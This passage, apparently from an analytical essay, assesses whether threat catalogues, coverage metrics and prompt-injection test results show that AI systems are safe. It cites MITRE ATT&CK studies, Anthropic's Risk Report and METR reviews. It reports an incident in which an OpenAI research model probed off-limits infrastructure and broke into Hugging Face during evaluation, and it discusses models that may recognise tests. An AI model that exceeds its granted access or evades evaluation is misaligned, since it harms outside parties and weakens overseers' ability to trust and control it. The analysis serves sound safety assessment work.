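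Chu is more critical of existing taxonomies, arguing that sorting threats by type of attack misclassifies alignment failures, which have no external adversary. Chu instead sorts threats by the part of the agent they affect and by how long they take to do harm. Chu placed 116 papers in this scheme, some in more than one place, and only 9 of the 144 placements were among the slow threats involving groups of agents, their suppliers or their governance. This suggests a gap in research, although Chu did all the coding alone. The survey partly repeats the problem it identifies, because its formal threat model still begins with an adversary who has a position, knowledge, a goal and a degree of persistence, and an AI model that drifts from its intended behaviour on its own has no such adversary.

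Chu also claims that no evaluation before deployment could detect this kind of failure. That is true by definition, because Chu defines drift as harmful behaviour that builds up through exposure to biased environments, without any triggering event, and that only monitoring across hundreds of sessions can reveal. The definition doesn't establish how many alignment failures are of this kind, and testers could look for some of them by simulating hundreds of sessions.

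In the Hugging Face case, a test did reveal the failure. The intrusion happened during an evaluation, before any release, though it still harmed Hugging Face. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that the research model's probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased during training, and an OpenAI team had noticed the message board in late May.

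## Does covering the matrix show that a system is safe?

Security teams often report their ATT&CK coverage as a percentage, and many buyers take 90% coverage to mean 90% secure. Researchers have been able to check how much the percentage means in ordinary computer security because there are real products to measure.

### Coverage in ordinary security

The most thorough check is by Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024), in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* They cite a 2020 survey in which 57% of security professionals used ATT&CK to judge the products they had deployed, and found 19 vendors using the framework in their advertisements.

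In October 2022, the researchers collected the detection rules of three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic, and of Sigma, a free crowdsourced collection. A detection rule is a search query over records of a computer's activity. One Carbon Black rule searches for the use of a Windows utility to wipe the event logs. Rule writers usually label each rule with one or more ATT&CK techniques. The version of ATT&CK used in the study had 191 techniques.

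| Ruleset | Labelled rules | Techniques with at least one rule | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% |

Even these figures make the commercial products look better than they are. When the researchers kept only the rules that vendors scored as high risk, Splunk's coverage fell to 25% and Elastic's to 26%. Carbon Black gives no risk scores, but keeping only its high-severity rules left 46%. Many techniques therefore count as covered only because of lower-priority rules, whose alerts a busy analyst would look at last.

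All three commercial products lacked rules for 53 of the techniques (28%). Three of the researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these and worked out the likely reasons, sometimes more than one per technique. For 21 techniques, no effective detection method seemed to exist, and MITRE says so itself for 14 of them. One example is malware that checks whether it has reached the intended victim before it runs, which is hard to detect because plenty of legitimate software also gathers information about the machine it is on. Thirteen techniques target systems other than the monitored computers, and 8 happen on outside platforms, as when an attacker studies a company's social media. Nine depend on which applications a particular customer uses.

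A vendor could raise its percentage by writing rules for some of these techniques anyway, but those rules would produce many false alarms, so a higher score can go with a worse product. Sigma's 79% doesn't show that it protects better than the others, because its crowdsourced rules may not all go through the same quality control.

The labels are also unreliable. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as a piece of malware or a hacking group, that appeared in the rules of at least two of the three commercial products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label. The labels matched completely for only one threat. Across all the threats, 37 of 296 labels matched, or 12.5%.

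Some of this disagreement is harmless, since a hacking group does many things and two vendors may have written rules for different ones. But the products also labeled identical events differently. Elastic and Splunk have nearly the same rule for suspicious use of nslookup, a tool that looks up internet addresses. Elastic files it under Command and Control and Splunk under Exfiltration, so an analyst using Elastic would think the intruder was directing a machine, while one using Splunk would think data was being stolen. The researchers consider both labels reasonable, and a MITRE employee told them that this variety might even be good. That is plausible when a label only helps explain an alert, but less so when someone adds up the labels and compares totals.

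The study covers only detection on individual computers, and its data are four years old. But *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (Markovic, 2026) reports on more recent research into 14,652 detections. That research found that 47% of the detections needed fixing and that one in three relevant ATT&CK techniques had coverage gaps.

### Counting the ways to carry out a technique

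MITRE has since developed a finer measure. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) introduces the Detection Coverage Calculator, which counts "implementations", or behaviourally distinct ways of carrying out a technique. An implementation is more specific than a technique but more general than one attacker's procedure. For example, an attacker who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can use PowerShell, edit the Registry (the Windows settings database), or call the tool schtasks.exe. ATT&CK treats these as one sub-technique, although they leave different traces.

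MITRE listed the implementations by using a language model to break down ATT&CK's examples and the tests in Atomic Red Team, a library of small simulated attacks. The calculator reads a team's rules and works out which implementations they would detect. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, the result is 2/8. The calculator also scores each rule for robustness (how hard the signal is for an attacker to avoid) and precision (how well the signal separates attacks from normal activity). A rule that looks for a particular file name is precise but not robust, because the attacker can rename the file.

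The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a technique has five implementations and a rule catches one of them. Technique coverage is 100% and implementation coverage is 20%. Now suppose there are ten such techniques and a team has time to write ten rules, each of which catches one implementation. The team could write one rule for each technique and report 100% technique coverage, or it could catch every implementation of two techniques and report 20%. Implementation coverage is 10 out of 50 either way. A manager who rewards technique coverage will get one rule per technique, whether or not that suits the threats the company faces.

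Neither number is the chance of catching an attacker. If nine in ten attackers use the one implementation the rule detects, the rule will catch most of them until they learn about it and switch. Low coverage can also be more useful than it sounds, because an intruder usually has to complete several steps and the defender only has to notice one. If an intrusion takes five steps and each has an independent 20% chance of being detected, the defender would notice about 67% of intrusions. In practice, the chances are rarely independent, since an attacker who has studied a product can avoid many of its rules at once.

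*Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, a companion case study from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, examines 144 Sigma rules for Windows security logs. It agrees with Virkud and colleagues that ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or how good the coverage is. But the new measure counts only the implementations that MITRE has identified, which are the eight in 2/8, so the score won't fall if an attacker finds a ninth.

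### Is the catalogue to blame for box-ticking?

In MITRE's defense, its guidance warns against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. Virkud and colleagues put most of the blame on the market. Vendors need something to advertise, consultants need something to recommend, and buyers need a way to check what both tell them. But they also asked MITRE to do more to discourage misuse. The calculator partly answers that request by giving defenders a better number to report. So far, its mappings to log data cover only Windows Security events and the Windows monitoring tool Sysmon.

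Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, makes nearly the opposite argument about ATLAS. In its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a "checkbox exercise". It suggests using ATLAS to support threat modelling, which means deciding which attacks a system has to withstand. It offers no data, but the argument is sensible, because a team that has never heard of memory poisoning won't check whether its agent is vulnerable to it.

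The two positions are compatible. A catalogue can help a team decide what to examine and still mislead a manager who counts the results. But the disagreement over labels somewhat weakens Thoughtworks' argument, because a vocabulary is less useful if two products label the same event differently.

The evidence of harmful box-ticking comes from ATT&CK, and the claim that ATLAS also encourages it is an inference from that evidence. The inference is reasonable because ATLAS has the same format and many of the same users, and companies that buy AI products also want a simple way to compare them. It would be stronger if vendors had started to advertise ATLAS coverage percentages and buyers had relied on them.

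### What a passed prompt-injection test means

Prompt injection is a harder case than the Windows example. Windows offers a limited number of ways to schedule a task, so MITRE can try to list them all. An attacker using prompt injection can word the hostile instruction in any number of ways, in any language, and split it across several documents. There is no total number of implementations, so nobody can say what share of them a defence covers.

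Testers can instead estimate how often attacks succeed, but a low rate doesn't rule out a successful attack by someone who tries many times. Suppose a team tries 300 injections and none works. If the attempts are independent, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar prompts would succeed. But if the true rate were 1%, an attacker who sent 300 new prompts would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Attackers also adjust their prompts after failures, so results from a fixed set of test prompts are even weaker evidence of how often real attacks would succeed.

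Feffer's idea of robustness suggests that it is better to put the defence where the attacker cannot easily get around it. An attacker who wants an agent to email out a customer list can phrase the request however they like, but the agent eventually has to send the email. A rule that the agent may not email strangers after reading untrusted text works the same way for every phrasing. Testers can check such a rule much more thoroughly than a filter for hostile language, but they still have to find every route by which data can leave. The rule also makes the agent less useful.

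### What a claim about alignment needs

For alignment, a developer has to show either that the model won't do serious harm of its own accord or that something will stop it if it tries. A list of safeguards can only support the second claim, and only if the safeguards work. In July 2026, OpenAI would have had isolation on its list because it intended its agents to work offline, but they still broke into Hugging Face.

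Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much more such an argument involves. Only two of the eight claims in its section on misalignment are about safeguards stopping catastrophic harm. The others include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that misalignment Anthropic already knows about is expected to do little harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this last claim with evidence from its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment.

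The two claims about safeguards are also among the more cautious. Anthropic says its safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophe from known misalignment or from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it from unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does. Anthropic also claims that its threat modelling is sufficient, so even this argument depends partly on a list of threats being complete enough.

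Finding no misalignment is good evidence that a model is aligned only if the tests would probably have detected misalignment. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and an assessment catches half of all misaligned models and never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers the chance to about 5%. If the assessment caught 95% of misaligned models, a clean result would lower it to about 0.6%. A checklist would show the same passed test in both cases. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make a clean result weaker evidence.

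Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), outside reviewers writing for METR, agreed as a best guess in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe was low in July. But they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also judged, from examples that the public version left out, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would have seen that monitoring existed but would have had little way to know how well it worked.

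Their review has limits too. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions, and they say that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's review. METR's other reviews of Anthropic also examine both the reasoning and the safeguards. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), about Claude Opus 4.6, separately assesses whether the report gives enough information and whether its analysis is rigorous.

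Jurkovic and colleagues thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. This is their most important finding for the coverage question, because that main reason gets weaker with every more capable model, even if the developer keeps every safeguard in place. It may not hold for long. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR also found that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.
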